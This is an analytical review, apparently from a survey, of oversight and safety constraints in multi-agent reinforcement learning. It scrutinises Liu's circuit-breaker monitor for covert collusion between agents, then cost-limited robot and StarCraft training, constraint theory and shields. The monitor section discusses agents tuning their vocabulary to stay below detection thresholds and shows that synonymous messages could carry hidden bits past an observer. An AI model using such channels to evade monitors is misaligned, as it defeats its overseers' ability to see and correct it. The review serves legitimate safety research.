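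The game itself also adds noise. Under the 2025 formula, the bonus alternated with the round number, so agents that always cooperate would average exactly 9.000 over 300 rounds. Two of the groups averaged more than that, so the bonus in 2026 probably depended on the digit, as the paper says, and some runs drew more even digits than others. For agents that always cooperate, luck with the digits alone makes the 300-round average vary by 1/√300, or about 0.058. The unmonitored runs varied by 0.054. This luck produces a typical difference of 0.037 between two groups of five runs, and the largest difference among the three groups is 0.041. These figures therefore show no clear effect of the monitors.

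So the final reward was unlikely to reveal a premium at the recommended setting. Agents end up at the reward ceiling unless a monitor keeps interrupting them when they already cooperate. A harder game, in which unmonitored agents kept improving until the end of training, would leave room for oversight to slow or halt that improvement.

### Four phases and a thin boundary

Liu varied the penalty threshold from 3 to 18 and the base of the shuffle threshold from 5 to 25, and sorted the outcomes into four phases.

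| Phase | Reward | Observer accuracy | Symbol frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Variance above 80% of its initial level | Any | Any |
| Covert collusion | High and stable | Below 0.85 | Any |
| Boundary oscillation | Any | 0.85 or more | Still shifting |
| Transparent convergence | Stable | Close to 1 | Settled |

In Liu's interpretation, agents in the second phase have a working private code, and agents in the third keep changing their vocabulary to stay just below the trigger threshold. The fourth phase is the target. Collapse occurs when the monitor erases the code so often that the agents never learn the task.

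The usual calibration settings are close to those at which training collapses. Liu found that training failed when the calibration ratio for reward variance dropped from its usual 0.80 to below 0.70, or when the ratio for symbol frequencies dropped from 0.50 to below 0.40. Liu draws the general lesson that regulators have to steer between "opaque prosperity and transparent desolation".

The collusion score explains much of the thinness. A perfectly readable pair that always cooperates scores about 8.2, so the monitor leaves it alone only if the penalty threshold is above 8.2 and the shuffle base, which the rule halves at perfect accuracy, is above 16.4. More than half the range of shuffle bases that Liu tried is below 16.4, and the recommended base of 18 is only about 10 percent above it. A sharp boundary is bound to appear near this point however the agents communicate, and a different score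 would move it. The middle setting, with thresholds of 7.5 and 11, fits this account, since Liu describes frequent erasures there. The paper gives no mean reward for that setting, so the premium can be calculated only for the two extreme settings, where it is roughly zero and 39 percent.

The 39 percent loss can't be attributed to transparency, because the strict setting penalizes readable agents too. It also doesn't clearly show that the agents became less capable. Liu describes them as trapped in a "functional vacuum", unable to learn the task, but freezing a perfectly cooperative pair almost continuously would cause a similar loss.

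The criterion for collapse would not distinguish between these explanations. If agents choose at random at the start of training, the variance of their joint reward is about 10.8 under the 2025 payoffs, so any variance above 8.6 counts as a collapse. If a perfectly cooperative pair keeps getting frozen, its joint reward switches between 0.1 and about 9, with a variance of about 20, so the system would classify it as collapsed. A pair that defected in every round would earn nothing, have zero variance and never count as collapsed. Liu could have tested whether strict oversight damaged the agents by switching the monitor off after training and measuring what they earned.

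### The premium in each form

Liu writes that at the recommended setting agents "pay a safety premium in exchange for training stability". The reported figures allow a rough check of both the premium and the stability.

| Form of premium | Recommended setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lower final reward | 0.1%, indistinguishable from zero | 38.8% |
| Slower learning | No figure | No figure |
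| Larger swings within a run | Deviation of 1.000, the least possible | No figure |
| Larger spread between runs | 0.087, against 0.054 without a monitor | 0.179 |
| Longer training time | 15 to 22% | No separate figure |

The only clear drawback of monitoring at the recommended setting is the extra time it takes. Liu attributes this mainly to running the observers, updating the score and comparing symbol frequencies, and calls it a necessary premium, but warns that it could be prohibitive on small devices. Unmonitored agents could complete between 1,725 and 1,830 rounds in the time monitored agents take to complete 1,500. The extra practice would not help agents that reach the ceiling after 200 rounds, but it might help considerably on a task where they were still improving.

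None of the figures shows that the agents' training became more stable. Results varied more between runs with the circuit breaker than without a monitor, though with five runs each, a gap of this size could easily be chance (p is about 0.38). Liu's comparison of the two monitors lists "negligible impact on training stability" as an advantage of the fixed one and temporary breakdowns of communication as a risk of the circuit breaker. The term "stability" makes more sense if it means avoiding further punishment. Agents that settle on a predictable code no longer set off freezes and erasures, so their training becomes steadier than it was while the monitor was intervening, but unmonitored agents would never have had those interruptions.

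Any unmeasured loss most likely comes from slower learning. Each freeze reduces a cooperating pair's reward by about 133 points, or 1 percent of what it would earn over 1,500 rounds, and each erasure forces 30 rounds of exploration. An average over the last 300 rounds omits any earlier losses, which total reward over the whole of training would have captured. Liu acknowledges the disruption after an erasure and describes it as a worthwhile premium for stopping covert codes from becoming established, but doesn't report the average number of freezes and erasures per run.

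### Whether the agents became more readable

Most of the evidence on readability comes from one of the five runs, seed 0. The figures cover its last 1,000 rounds.

| Measure | Fixed monitor | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean observer accuracy | 0.858 | 0.938 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| Rounds with accuracy below 0.5 | 75 | 14 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.214 | 0.122 |

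The mean rose by 8 percentage points, or 9.3 percent in relative terms. Across all five runs, Liu counts 45 near-total failures (rounds with accuracy below 0.1) under the fixed monitor and 31 under the circuit breaker. Such failures were rare in both groups, at 0.9 and 0.6 percent of 5,000 rounds each. Even if the failures were independent, the drop from 45 to 31 would have a p-value slightly above 0.1.

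Liu measures the capability lost with the circuit breaker against having no monitor, but the readability gained against the fixed monitor, so these figures don't show how readable the agents would have been without monitoring. An observer that watched them without ever intervening would have provided that measurement.

Seed 0 is also an odd choice for the run Liu calls representative. Under the fixed monitor, the five runs had 166 rounds with accuracy below 0.5, and 75 of them were in seed 0. The other four runs averaged about 23 each. The improvement from 75 to 14 is therefore relative to an unusually bad run, and Liu does not give the circuit breaker's total for all five runs.

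The two groups' accuracy was also measured differently. The fixed monitor's accuracy comes from a single observer, while the circuit breaker's is an average over three. Liu says that the averaging "smooths per-observer noise", and it would do so even if the agents behaved identically. Averaging three independent observers divides the standard deviation by √3, which would reduce the fixed monitor's 0.214 to 0.124, close to the circuit breaker's 0.122. Real observers watching the same agents would share some of their errors, so averaging probably explains less than the whole reduction. But the reported 43 percent fall in volatility is not evidence of calmer agents until someone separates the effect of averaging from any change in the agents' behavior. Averaging also raises the lowest value and reduces the number of very bad rounds, because several observers have to do badly in the same round.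 It does not raise the mean, so the increase from 0.858 to 0.938 is the best evidence in the table, though it comes from one run. A fair test would use the same observers to judge both groups.

An observer could also score well without reading anything. Liu lists the five most common messages under the circuit breaker:

| Message | Occurrences | Action that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 9,936 | Cooperate, 100% |
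| 15, 2 | 9,731 | Cooperate, 100% |
| 2, 22 | 9,707 | Cooperate, 100% |
| 14, 23 | 9,150 | Cooperate, 100% |
| 10, 11 | 1,524 | Cooperate, 100% |

All of them precede cooperation, so these messages don't distinguish one action from another. The rewards also imply that defection was rare, since a pair loses 5 or 6 points when one agent defects. A group that averages about 9 must therefore cooperate in roughly 99 percent of rounds or more. An observer that ignored every message and always predicted cooperation would have been right about that often in the last 300 rounds. Under both monitors, the actual observers did worse than this over the last 1,000 rounds. Some of the gap may come from defections earlier in that window, for example after erasures. Some may come from how Liu trained the observers. They learn only from the current round and don't store earlier ones, so they can respond erratically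 to a message they have rarely seen.

The near-total failures, which Liu calls "deep deception events" and takes as proof of a hidden code, may have a similarly ordinary cause. In the paper, accuracy probably means the probability an observer gave to the action that occurred. An observer that has watched hundreds of rounds of cooperation might put the chance of defection at 0.3 percent. If the second agent then defects once, perhaps because training makes it try other actions now and then, the recorded accuracy would be 0.003, which is the lowest value under the fixed monitor. Three observers with the same expectation would all fail in the same round. Liu does not report the agents' actions in those rounds, which would show whether the observers had missed a secret code or a stray defection.

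Liu interprets the perfect match between common messages and cooperation as "semantic degradation", in which monitored agents give up complex codes for primitive ones. The paper has no corresponding table for unmonitored agents. But in the 2025 experiment, Liu's unmonitored agents used mainly a single cooperative message after 200 rounds, so this game may produce simple signals even without oversight.

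It is also unclear which agents sent the messages. Liu analysed 214,298 messages, but five runs of 1,500 rounds contain only 7,500 rounds, fewer than the number of times the most common message appears. The sample must therefore include other runs or several messages per round. Without knowing which, a reader can't connect the messages to the accuracy figures.

Perfect predictability would not prevent hidden communication either. Liu argues that it does, because the entropy of the action given the message (the uncertainty about what the second agent will do once an observer has seen the message) is zero. But an agent could hide information in its choice among messages that mean the same thing. Four equally common ways of saying "cooperate" can carry up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits each time, enough to tell the partner which of four situations holds, and an observer that predicts only the next action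 would still be right every time. Nothing suggests that the agents did this, and the game gives them no reason to, but the test would not have detected it.

### Putting reward and readability in one number

Since mean reward ignores how well anyone can monitor the agents, Liu proposes a combined measure called transparency-adjusted utility:

TAU = R × A,

with R for joint reward and A for observer accuracy. Liu says that the fixed monitor does badly on it during failures and the circuit breaker stays stable, but publishes no values. Multiplying the five-run rewards by the accuracies from seed 0 gives about 7.75 for the fixed monitor and 8.44 for the circuit breaker, a gain of 9 percent. On this measure the circuit breaker has no premium relative to the fixed monitor. The strict setting still does, since even perfect accuracy would leave it at 5.5.

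All of the 9 percent comes from accuracy, so any doubt about what accuracy means here also applies to transparency-adjusted utility. The measure also treats a 1 percent fall in reward as acceptable whenever accuracy rises by slightly more than 1 percent. That may be too strict for a pair of agents choosing routes and far too lenient for agents setting prices that consumers have to pay. If reward rises by 10 percent while accuracy stays the same, Liu's transparency-adjusted utility and collusion score both rise by 10 percent, so the agents are rated as more valuable but also as more suspicious, and the collusion score triggers punishment.

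### What the design leaves untested

The unmonitored agents communicate through the same 32 symbols as all the other agents. The comparison therefore leaves out any reward that agents lose by having to use symbols, although the monitor could not work without symbols. Measuring that loss would require another group of agents with unrestricted messages.

The circuit breaker also differs from the fixed monitor in many ways at once, with a rotating pool of observers, moving thresholds, penalties, freezes and erasures. Liu proposes separating these in future work, for example by erasing the code without resetting the optimiser, or rotating the observers without adjusting the thresholds. This matters for the premium because the components add very different amounts to it. If the rotating observers alone produced the rise in accuracy, the freezes and erasures would add to the premium without a benefit.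 If the readable agents at the recommended setting hardly ever triggered an intervention, most of the extra training time may instead go to monitoring agents that need no correction.

Liu acknowledges several other limits. The method covers two agents, and with more of them a monitor would first have to work out who is colluding with whom. Rarely used messages remained harder to interpret than common ones. Agents may also become predictable because the monitor rewards the appearance of transparency. Here Liu cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people or programs start to optimise for it. Liu therefore claims that the method discourages covert codes, but not that it eliminates them.

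Liu says that low accuracy may reflect a simple task instead of evasion, and that cases with a settled pattern of symbols should count as transparent. This contradicts the criteria for the phases, which classify any stable, high reward with accuracy below 0.85 as covert collusion. Liu also suggests matching the intensity of oversight to the difficulty of the task. Safety-critical settings would get a rotating pool and erasures, moderately complex ones would get one fixed observer, and simple two-way decisions that agents learn quickly and reliably on their own would get no supervision. The game in this experiment would need no monitor under that rule, because agents choose between two moves and settle on cooperation within about 200 rounds.

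## Robot and StarCraft teams trained under cost limits

In the circuit-breaker game, agents reached the reward ceiling within a few hundred rounds, so oversight had little room to reduce their reward. Simulated robots and StarCraft units are a harder test because their policies keep improving for millions of steps, and in several of the robot tasks the forbidden behaviour itself earns reward. Teams trained under cost limits often earn much less than teams without limits, but comparisons between training methods show that the limits account for only part of the gap.

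### A learned price and a constrained step

Most of these experiments use two methods that Gu, Kuba and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021). The simpler one, MAPPO-Lagrangian, adds a penalty for cost to the standard team method, MAPPO, and learns how heavily to weight that penalty during training.

1. The team plays several episodes with its current policies and records the reward and cost of every step.
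2. Two critics, one for reward and one for cost, give each action a reward advantage, A_R, and a cost advantage, A_C. Each is the actual outcome minus the critic's prediction.
3. The algorithm combines the two into A = A_R − λA_C, where λ is the price.
4. Each agent's policy shifts towards actions with a positive A. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20 percent in one round.
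5. The price rises if the team's cost exceeded the limit and falls if it did not.

Suppose an action brings 2 more units of reward and 3 more units of cost than expected. If the penalty per unit of cost is 0.5, the action's combined advantage is +0.5, so the agent will take it more often. If the penalty is 1, the advantage is −1 and the agent will take it less often.

This method becomes overcautious when the penalty weight is too high and falls too slowly. In Patel and Truong's experiments, the weight started at 0.78, with a step size of 0.00001. If a team's cost is 2 and the limit is 25, the usual rule lowers the weight by only 23 × 0.00001 = 0.00023 per update. At that rate, the weight would take about 3,400 updates to reach zero. Until then, the method penalizes the team for harm that the limit would have allowed.

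MACPO, the other method, keeps no running price. The agents update in turn, and each update takes account of the changes that earlier agents have just made. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, set out the calculation for a single agent. The algorithm estimates g, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises reward, and b, the direction that raises cost. It then looks for the change Δ that will

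maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here c is the current cost minus the limit, so the first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second condition is a trust region, where the matrix H measures how strongly a change in parameters shifts the action probabilities and δ caps that shift. The algorithm then tests the step and shortens it if necessary. If no permitted step would satisfy the limit, the agent takes a recovery step that lowers cost without regard to reward.

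Gu and colleagues prove that no update in an idealised version of this procedure lowers the team's reward or breaks a limit, but the proof needs extremely small steps. Their bound on how much cost can rise multiplies the distance the policies move by 4γ·max|A_C| / (1 − γ)². With the discount factor of 0.96 that Patel and Truong used, this multiplier is 2,400 times the largest cost advantage. Practical versions therefore use a fixed trust region and sampled estimates, and lose the guarantee. They can still learn slowly, because the trust region limits every step and recovery steps do not improve task performance. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MAPPO-Lagrangian as quicker to compute on most difficult tasks, but without a hard guarantee even in theory.

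### Allowing violations early in training

Patel and Truong suspected that both methods suppress exploration, and designed Co2PO to let agents warn each other instead. Each agent has a small network that predicts whether it will soon incur a cost. When the predicted risk passes a threshold, the agent writes its state, its intention and a signal about giving way to a shared board. The other agents read up to three entries before they act. Co2PO also uses a learned penalty weight, but starts it at 0.1.

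The tests used seven tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with recorded costs, and took rival methods from its code library, SafePO. In four "velocity" tasks, two to six agents each control some of the joints of one robot, a two-legged HalfCheetah or a four-legged Ant. Running fast earns reward, but the team incurs a cost for each step in which the robot exceeds a speed limit. The cost budget of 25 per episode allows speeding in about 2.5 percent of a 1,000-step episode. Each method trained for 3 million steps from three random starting points.

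The table gives averages over the four velocity tasks. "Early return" covers the first million steps, and "feasible return" is the best return at any checkpoint that met the budget. HAPPO is related to MAPPO, but its agents update in turn. Neither method accounts for cost. The final returns are calculated from the per-task figures in the paper's appendix.

| Method | Early return | Peak cost | Feasible return | Final return | Final cost |
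|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no limit | 1,023 | 855 | 866 | 2,330 | 525 |
| HAPPO, no limit | 1,124 | 792 | 1,023 | 2,534 | 536 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 881 | 2 | 1,593 | 1,482 | 1.5 |
| MACPO | 622 | 79 | 738 | 663 | 6.9 |
| Co2PO | 1,221 | 231 | 1,709 | 1,621 | 12.3 |

Co2PO earned 39 percent more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian early in training and 7 percent more at its best checkpoint that met the cost limit, but its peak cost was far higher. Patel and Truong conclude that tolerating bounded violations early lets a team learn faster and reach a better policy that still meets the limit.

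Tolerating violations can explain only part of the early gain. MAPPO doesn't penalize violations at all and still scored only 1,023, so removing the penalty accounts for about 142 of the 340 points between MAPPO-Lagrangian and Co2PO. The rest must come from something else, possibly communication or the learning rate for the agents' policies, which was more than five times higher in Co2PO than in MAPPO-Lagrangian.

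An ablation suggests that communication explains Co2PO's better final policy. Patel and Truong removed the shared board and left the rest of Co2PO unchanged, including its low starting penalty and high learning rate. Feasible return fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one HalfCheetah task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on one Ant task. These returns are close to MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374, so Co2PO's looser start did not produce a better compliant policy without the board.

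The violations also lasted longer than the word "early" suggests. The appendix lists when each method became compliant, apparently meaning the point after which its cost stayed within the budget. MAPPO-Lagrangian got there at 16,000 steps. Co2PO took between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the 3 million steps, and 29 to 45 percent of its evaluation episodes exceeded the budget. That hurts nobody if training takes place in a simulator. For robots that learn among people, the peak cost matters more than the 7 percent gain. (The per-task peaks in the appendix average 137 for Co2PO and 557 for MAPPO, well below the published means, but they rank the three constrained methods in the same order.)

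In the other three tasks, called MultiGoal, Ant robots navigate to goals in a shared space. The paper's text states that no method met the budget in any of them, but the appendix shows that all five methods had zero cost throughout training on the easiest task, MultiGoal-0. On the two harder tasks, every method ended far above the budget, with costs between 47 and 87.

MultiGoal-0 is a useful control because no costs occur in it, so a cost limit can't reduce reward. Final returns still ranged from 0.14 for MACPO to 10 for HAPPO, and MACPO's low return can't be the result of avoiding harm. MAPPO earned 2.44 and MAPPO-Lagrangian 6.08, although the two should behave similarly when there is nothing to penalise. The most likely explanation is differences in training settings, which can evidently outweigh most safety premiums and make a constrained method look either better or worse.

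### Learning inside a simulated model

CA-MAMBA, the method Shmueli and Shperberg tested on StarCraft and on robots, aims to speed up learning. After each real episode, a network called a world model learns to predict what will happen next, including the reward and each agent's cost. It then generates imagined sequences of 15 steps, starting from situations the team has actually encountered. The agents' policies learn only from these sequences, so the agents get far more practice from each real episode.

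The penalty weight on cost, however, is learned from real episodes. On the two tasks where Shmueli and Shperberg compared imagined with real cost under the learned weight, the model underestimated real cost by about a third. A weight based on imagined cost would have stopped rising too soon.

In the StarCraft tests, each unit is an agent and the team fights the game's scripted enemy. The cost is the number of units lost, plus any survivors if enemies remain at the end, so a team can't avoid the cost by hiding. Twelve battle maps with two cost limits each gave 24 configurations. After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on 23 configurations and a higher win rate on 22.

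Shmueli and Shperberg then trained MAPPO-Lagrangian for longer and recorded when it matched CA-MAMBA on both cost and win rate. They left out the one configuration in which CA-MAMBA never won.

| Interactions MAPPO-Lagrangian needed | Configurations |
|---|---|
| 5 times as many | 3 |
| 10 times | 7 |
| 20 times | 3 |
| 50 times | 5 |
| More than 50 times | 5 |

The median is 20 times, but because results were checked only at these multiples, the true median lies somewhere between 10 and 20. At 50 times the interactions, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both measures in 18 of the 24 configurations. CA-MAMBA's advantage is therefore that it needs less experience, and MAPPO-Lagrangian did poorly early on mostly because it had not yet learned to fight.

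CA-MAMBA needs fewer interactions, but each one takes more computation. On a map called 8m, it took about 16 hours to complete 100,000 interactions, while MAPPO-Lagrangian could have completed roughly 2.5 million in that time. The trade is good when real interactions are slow or dangerous, but it may not be with a fast simulator.

On three velocity tasks with the usual cost limit of 25, CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as either rival after a million interactions. All three methods met the limit, but the rivals' near-zero costs are weak evidence of safety because their robots had barely learned to run and couldn't yet break the rule.

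Faster learning also meant earlier harm. In the first million interactions on one Ant task, CA-MAMBA's episodes exceeded the cost limit by about 14,500 units in total, while MACPO's hardly exceeded it. Counting cost below the limit as well, MACPO accumulated about 93,000 units over 10 million interactions and ended with a weaker policy than CA-MAMBA had reached with 23,000 units. CA-MAMBA therefore did more harm per interaction, but less harm to reach a given level of skill.

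### What happens when the price changes

The clearest evidence on safety premiums comes from runs in which Shmueli and Shperberg kept the learner the same and varied only the weight on cost. CA-MAMBA rescales the reward and cost advantages to have the same spread, so a weight of 1 makes cost and reward count equally. On 8m, a battle with eight marines on each side, the limit was zero losses, and each rule for setting the weight had three runs.

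| Rule for the price | Final price | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned from imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Learned from measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Feedback controller | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

Raising the penalty for losses from 0 to 1 cut the cost by two thirds and raised the win rate by 34 percentage points, so the team gave up no reward for safety here. This is probably because marines that survive can keep shooting, so by learning to avoid losses the team also learned to fight better.

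The penalty weight of 5, at which the agents avoided combat, failed even as a safety measure. Almost every battle ran out of time with enemies remaining, so surviving marines counted as lost and the cost was the maximum of 8.

The feedback controller failed in the same way. It sets the penalty partly from the latest violation, and untrained teams lose all eight marines, so the penalty passed 8 within the first 600 interactions. Hiding also incurs a cost of 8, so nothing brought the penalty back down. The learned penalties started near zero and rose slowly, so the agents had time to learn how to win. None of the six rules introduced a high penalty late, so these runs don't show whether a team that had already learned to win would also have given up at a penalty of 5.

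Running speed is different because a robot that slows down earns less reward. Shmueli and Shperberg repeated the comparison on a HalfCheetah controlled by two agents, with a strict cost limit of 5 and the usual limit of 25.

| Rule for the price | Reward, limit 5 | Cost, limit 5 | Reward, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 2,683 | 474 | 2,550 | 400 |
| Learned from measured cost | 1,974 | 18.2 | 2,527 | 16.6 |
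| The same, starting at 1 | 2,266 | 4.0 | 2,605 | 19.1 |
| The same, with steps ten times larger | 1,481 | 4.6 | 1,149 | 0.0 |
| Learned from imagined cost | 1,971 | 29.1 | 1,913 | 87.0 |
| Feedback controller | 2,077 | 6.1 | 1,555 | 25.3 |
| Fixed at 1, first set | 1,954 | 0.6 | 2,282 | 2.7 |
| Fixed at 1, second set | 1,985 | 2.4 | 1,905 | 1.2 |

At the limit of 25, the learned penalty weight cut cost from at least 400 to about 17 and left reward almost unchanged. Training with a fixed weight doesn't use the limit, so the two reward columns show repeat runs of the same setup. Pooling them gives an average reward of about 2,617 at a weight of 0 and 2,032 at a weight of 1. That would be a safety premium of 22 percent for removing more than 99 percent of the cost, but the difference in reward is smaller than one standard error because rewards at a weight of 0 varied enormously between runs.

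The standard deviation between runs was 1,402 and 1,623 in the two sets without a price. It ranged from 22 to 713 in the twelve sets with fixed, learned or controlled prices, leaving aside the larger steps. Pricing cost seems to have made training more repeatable on this task, which is a form of the stability that the circuit-breaker experiment was supposed to show but did not. With only three runs per set, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

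### Loss from the limit and loss from the method

The row with larger steps shows the loss caused by a poor method rather than by the limit. At the limit of 25, the original price rule and the faster one used the same learner on the same task, and both kept within the limit, but the faster rule earned 1,149 instead of 2,527. The limit was the same in both cases, so it can't explain this 55 percent drop. The price rose further than it needed to and drove an acceptable cost down to zero. At the limit of 5, which the original rule missed, the faster rule complied, at a loss of 25 percent.

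MAPPO-Lagrangian similarly wasted most of its cost budget in Patel and Truong's results, using only 1.5 of 25 units on tasks that reward speeding. On the same two-agent HalfCheetah, it had a return of 1,882 at a cost of 1.1, while unrestricted MAPPO had a return of 3,068 at a cost of 667. A team that used the unrestricted policies in 3.6 percent of episodes and the cautious ones in the rest would average a return of about 1,925 at a cost of 25. That mixture would comply with the limit as written and have a higher return than MAPPO-Lagrangian, though nobody would want a robot that speeds wildly in one episode out of 28.

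Both research groups used this robot and this limit, so comparing their results shows roughly how much of the loss came from the limit and how much from the learner. MAPPO-Lagrangian scored 1,186 points below MAPPO. CA-MAMBA scored 2,527 within the limit, 645 more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, so a better learner could recover at least that much of the loss. The limit therefore accounts for at most 541 points, or 18 percent of MAPPO's return.

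This estimate is fragile. Patel and Truong averaged separate evaluation episodes in which agents always took their preferred action, while Shmueli and Shperberg averaged training episodes. Both groups took MAPPO-Lagrangian from SafePO, but one got 1,882 after 3 million steps and the other got 1,141 after 10 million. A better learner without a limit might also score above 3,068, which would mean the limit lowers the score by more than estimated.

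On the Ant robots, much of the apparent safety premium is extra training time. Shmueli and Shperberg's MAPPO-Lagrangian teams earned rewards of 1,580 and 1,866 within the cost limit after 10 million steps. Patel and Truong's MAPPO teams, which had no cost limit, earned 1,386 and 1,486 after 3 million steps.

### Blaming the right agent

Penalties can also slow a team when they fall on the wrong members. Suppose three robots are pushing a heavy package that is about to hit an obstacle. One should push sideways while the others keep going. If training penalises all three equally, they may all stop pushing. Zheng and colleagues' method, SafeDiSTL, uses a simulator to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, and divides the penalty in proportion.

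It also adds to a team's cost only when a violation exceeds the team's worst so far in the episode, and then adds only the excess. If the package overlaps an obstacle by 2, 5, 3 and then 6 centimetres, the added costs are 2, 3, 0 and 1. They sum to 6, the worst overlap, whereas counting the full overlap at every step would give 16.

Zheng and colleagues compared constrained teams with unrestricted MAPPO on three kinds of task, each with six training runs. In the navigation task, four agents had to stay in communication range while passing through two narrow gaps. The last column counts episodes in which the team both reached the goal and stayed connected.

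| Navigation method | Reached the goal | Stayed connected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no limit | 51% | 1% | 1% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 57% | 33% |
| MACPO | 12% | 31% | 4% |
| SafeDiSTL | 72% | 55% | 44% |

The constraint helped here. Zheng and colleagues explain that agents collide with fewer obstacles when they stay together in the gaps, so a rule about communication also led them to a better route. MAPPO still had the highest training reward, 130 against 125 for SafeDiSTL, which puts the constraint's premium at 4 percent. There was no premium in arrivals, which are the purpose of the task.

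Moving the package was harder. With one obstacle, unrestricted teams delivered it in 76 percent of episodes and SafeDiSTL teams in 42 percent. But about seven in eight of the unrestricted teams' deliveries broke the rule against touching obstacles. They delivered the package without contact in only 9 percent of episodes, compared with 36 percent for SafeDiSTL teams. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL teams made contact-free deliveries in only 3.5 percent of episodes, so the method was still far from solving the task. MACPO teams never delivered the package, and with one obstacle they met the constraint in only 9 percent of episodes. An observer who looked only at reward could mistake this failure to learn anything useful for excessive caution.

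The third task was to control traffic through a shared city centre without overloading it. SafeDiSTL completed 71 percent as many trips as unrestricted MAPPO and cut the time above the limit by 99.7 percent. MACPO completed 48 percent as many trips, and MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 42 percent as many.

In an ablation, a version that blamed all agents equally but kept the penalty for new worst violations completed 79 percent as many trips as MAPPO and spent less time over the limit than MAPPO-Lagrangian. Dividing the blame therefore did not explain the success with traffic, although it was essential with the package, where the equal-blame version delivered almost nothing. The traffic limit itself can account for at most about 21 of the 58 percentage points that MAPPO-Lagrangian lost. The other 37 or so reflect how it learned. When Zheng and colleagues kept equal blame and changed only the algorithm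 that updates the penalty weight, the teams completed as many trips as MAPPO and overloaded the centre just as often.

### Strict limits need more experience

A theorem in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) separates the two kinds of loss without relying on any particular benchmark. It concerns how many episodes a learner needs to come within ε of the best reward that the limit permits. Because reward that the limit rules out doesn't count as a loss here, this number measures only the extra difficulty of learning.

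Their result assumes a single learner with S possible states and A possible actions, both finite. Episodes last H steps, and the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. The learner knows both but doesn't know how its actions change the state, and there is one limit on expected total cost. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the required numbers of episodes are:

| Requirement on the final policy | Episodes needed |
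|---|---|
| Cost may exceed the limit by up to ε | SAH³ / ε² |
| Cost may not exceed the limit at all | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |

The first number equals the known minimum for learning with no limit, so a limit that the learner may exceed slightly makes learning no harder, at least by this measure. A strict limit multiplies the number by H²/ζ², where the slack ζ is the limit minus the cost of the safest possible policy.

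The factor of H²/ζ² comes from the safety margin that a strict limit requires. Because the learner can only estimate costs, it has to aim below the limit by some margin m. It can do this by mixing the best permitted policy with the safest one, using the safest in a share m/ζ of episodes. This lowers the expected cost by at least m and the reward by at most Hm/ζ. To keep the lost reward within ε, m can't be larger than εζ/H. The learner must therefore estimate its costs to within εζ/H instead of ε. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so it rises by a factor of H²/ζ².

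In the warehouse example, the creeping robot never bumps into anything, so the slack equals the limit. Tightening the limit from 4 bumps to 1 would multiply the strict bound by 16. In a velocity task with 1,000 steps and a robot that can stand still, tightening the limit from 25 to 5 would multiply it by 25. These ratios don't predict training times for real robots, whose states aren't finite, but Shmueli and Shperberg's results also suggest that tighter limits are harder to meet. Their learned penalty met the limit of 25 on all three robots and missed the tighter limits on all three.

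No algorithm can remove the 1/ζ² factor in general. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) proved a matching lower bound for tasks with discounted rewards, which holds even when the learner can use a simulator to try any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an upper bound with the same factor for tasks that continue indefinitely.

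The theorem doesn't cover teams whose members act separately, and its guarantee of zero violations applies to the policy that training returns, not to every episode during training. It also requires that some policy can stay below the limit by a margin, ζ, and the strict bound grows without limit as ζ approaches zero. A limit of zero casualties in StarCraft leaves no margin, because no policy can lose fewer than zero units. MAPPO-Lagrangian was the only tested method that met a zero-casualty limit on any map within 5 million interactions, and it did so in a battle of two marines against a single enemy.

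## Blocking and interrupting agents while they learn

Unlike a cost limit, a shield uses rules that its designers supply in advance, so agents don't have to cause harm before they learn to avoid it. It should also restrict exploration more than any penalty does, since agents can't try the actions it blocks. Yet in several experiments, shielded agents earned more reward than unshielded ones, because the blocked actions would have interfered with learning.

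### What a shield checks and substitutes

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields from single learners to teams. The designers write down a rule, such as "two agents never occupy the same square", and a rough model of how actions change the situation. A program computes every situation from which the team can keep to the rule forever. A joint action (one action per agent) counts as safe if it keeps the team in one of those situations. The shield therefore also blocks moves that are harmless now but would make a later collision unavoidable.

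During training, the shield checks the joint action the agents propose. If that action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible, and penalizes the agents whose actions it changed. Suppose one agent stays still in a corridor while its neighbour tries to move onto the same square. The shield makes the neighbour stay put and deducts a point from its reward.

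ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this with two agents on four small maps, where reaching a target earned 100 points. The table gives the average reward after training. The last column gives the results when each region of the map had a separate shield.

| Map | No shield | One team shield | Regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
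| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

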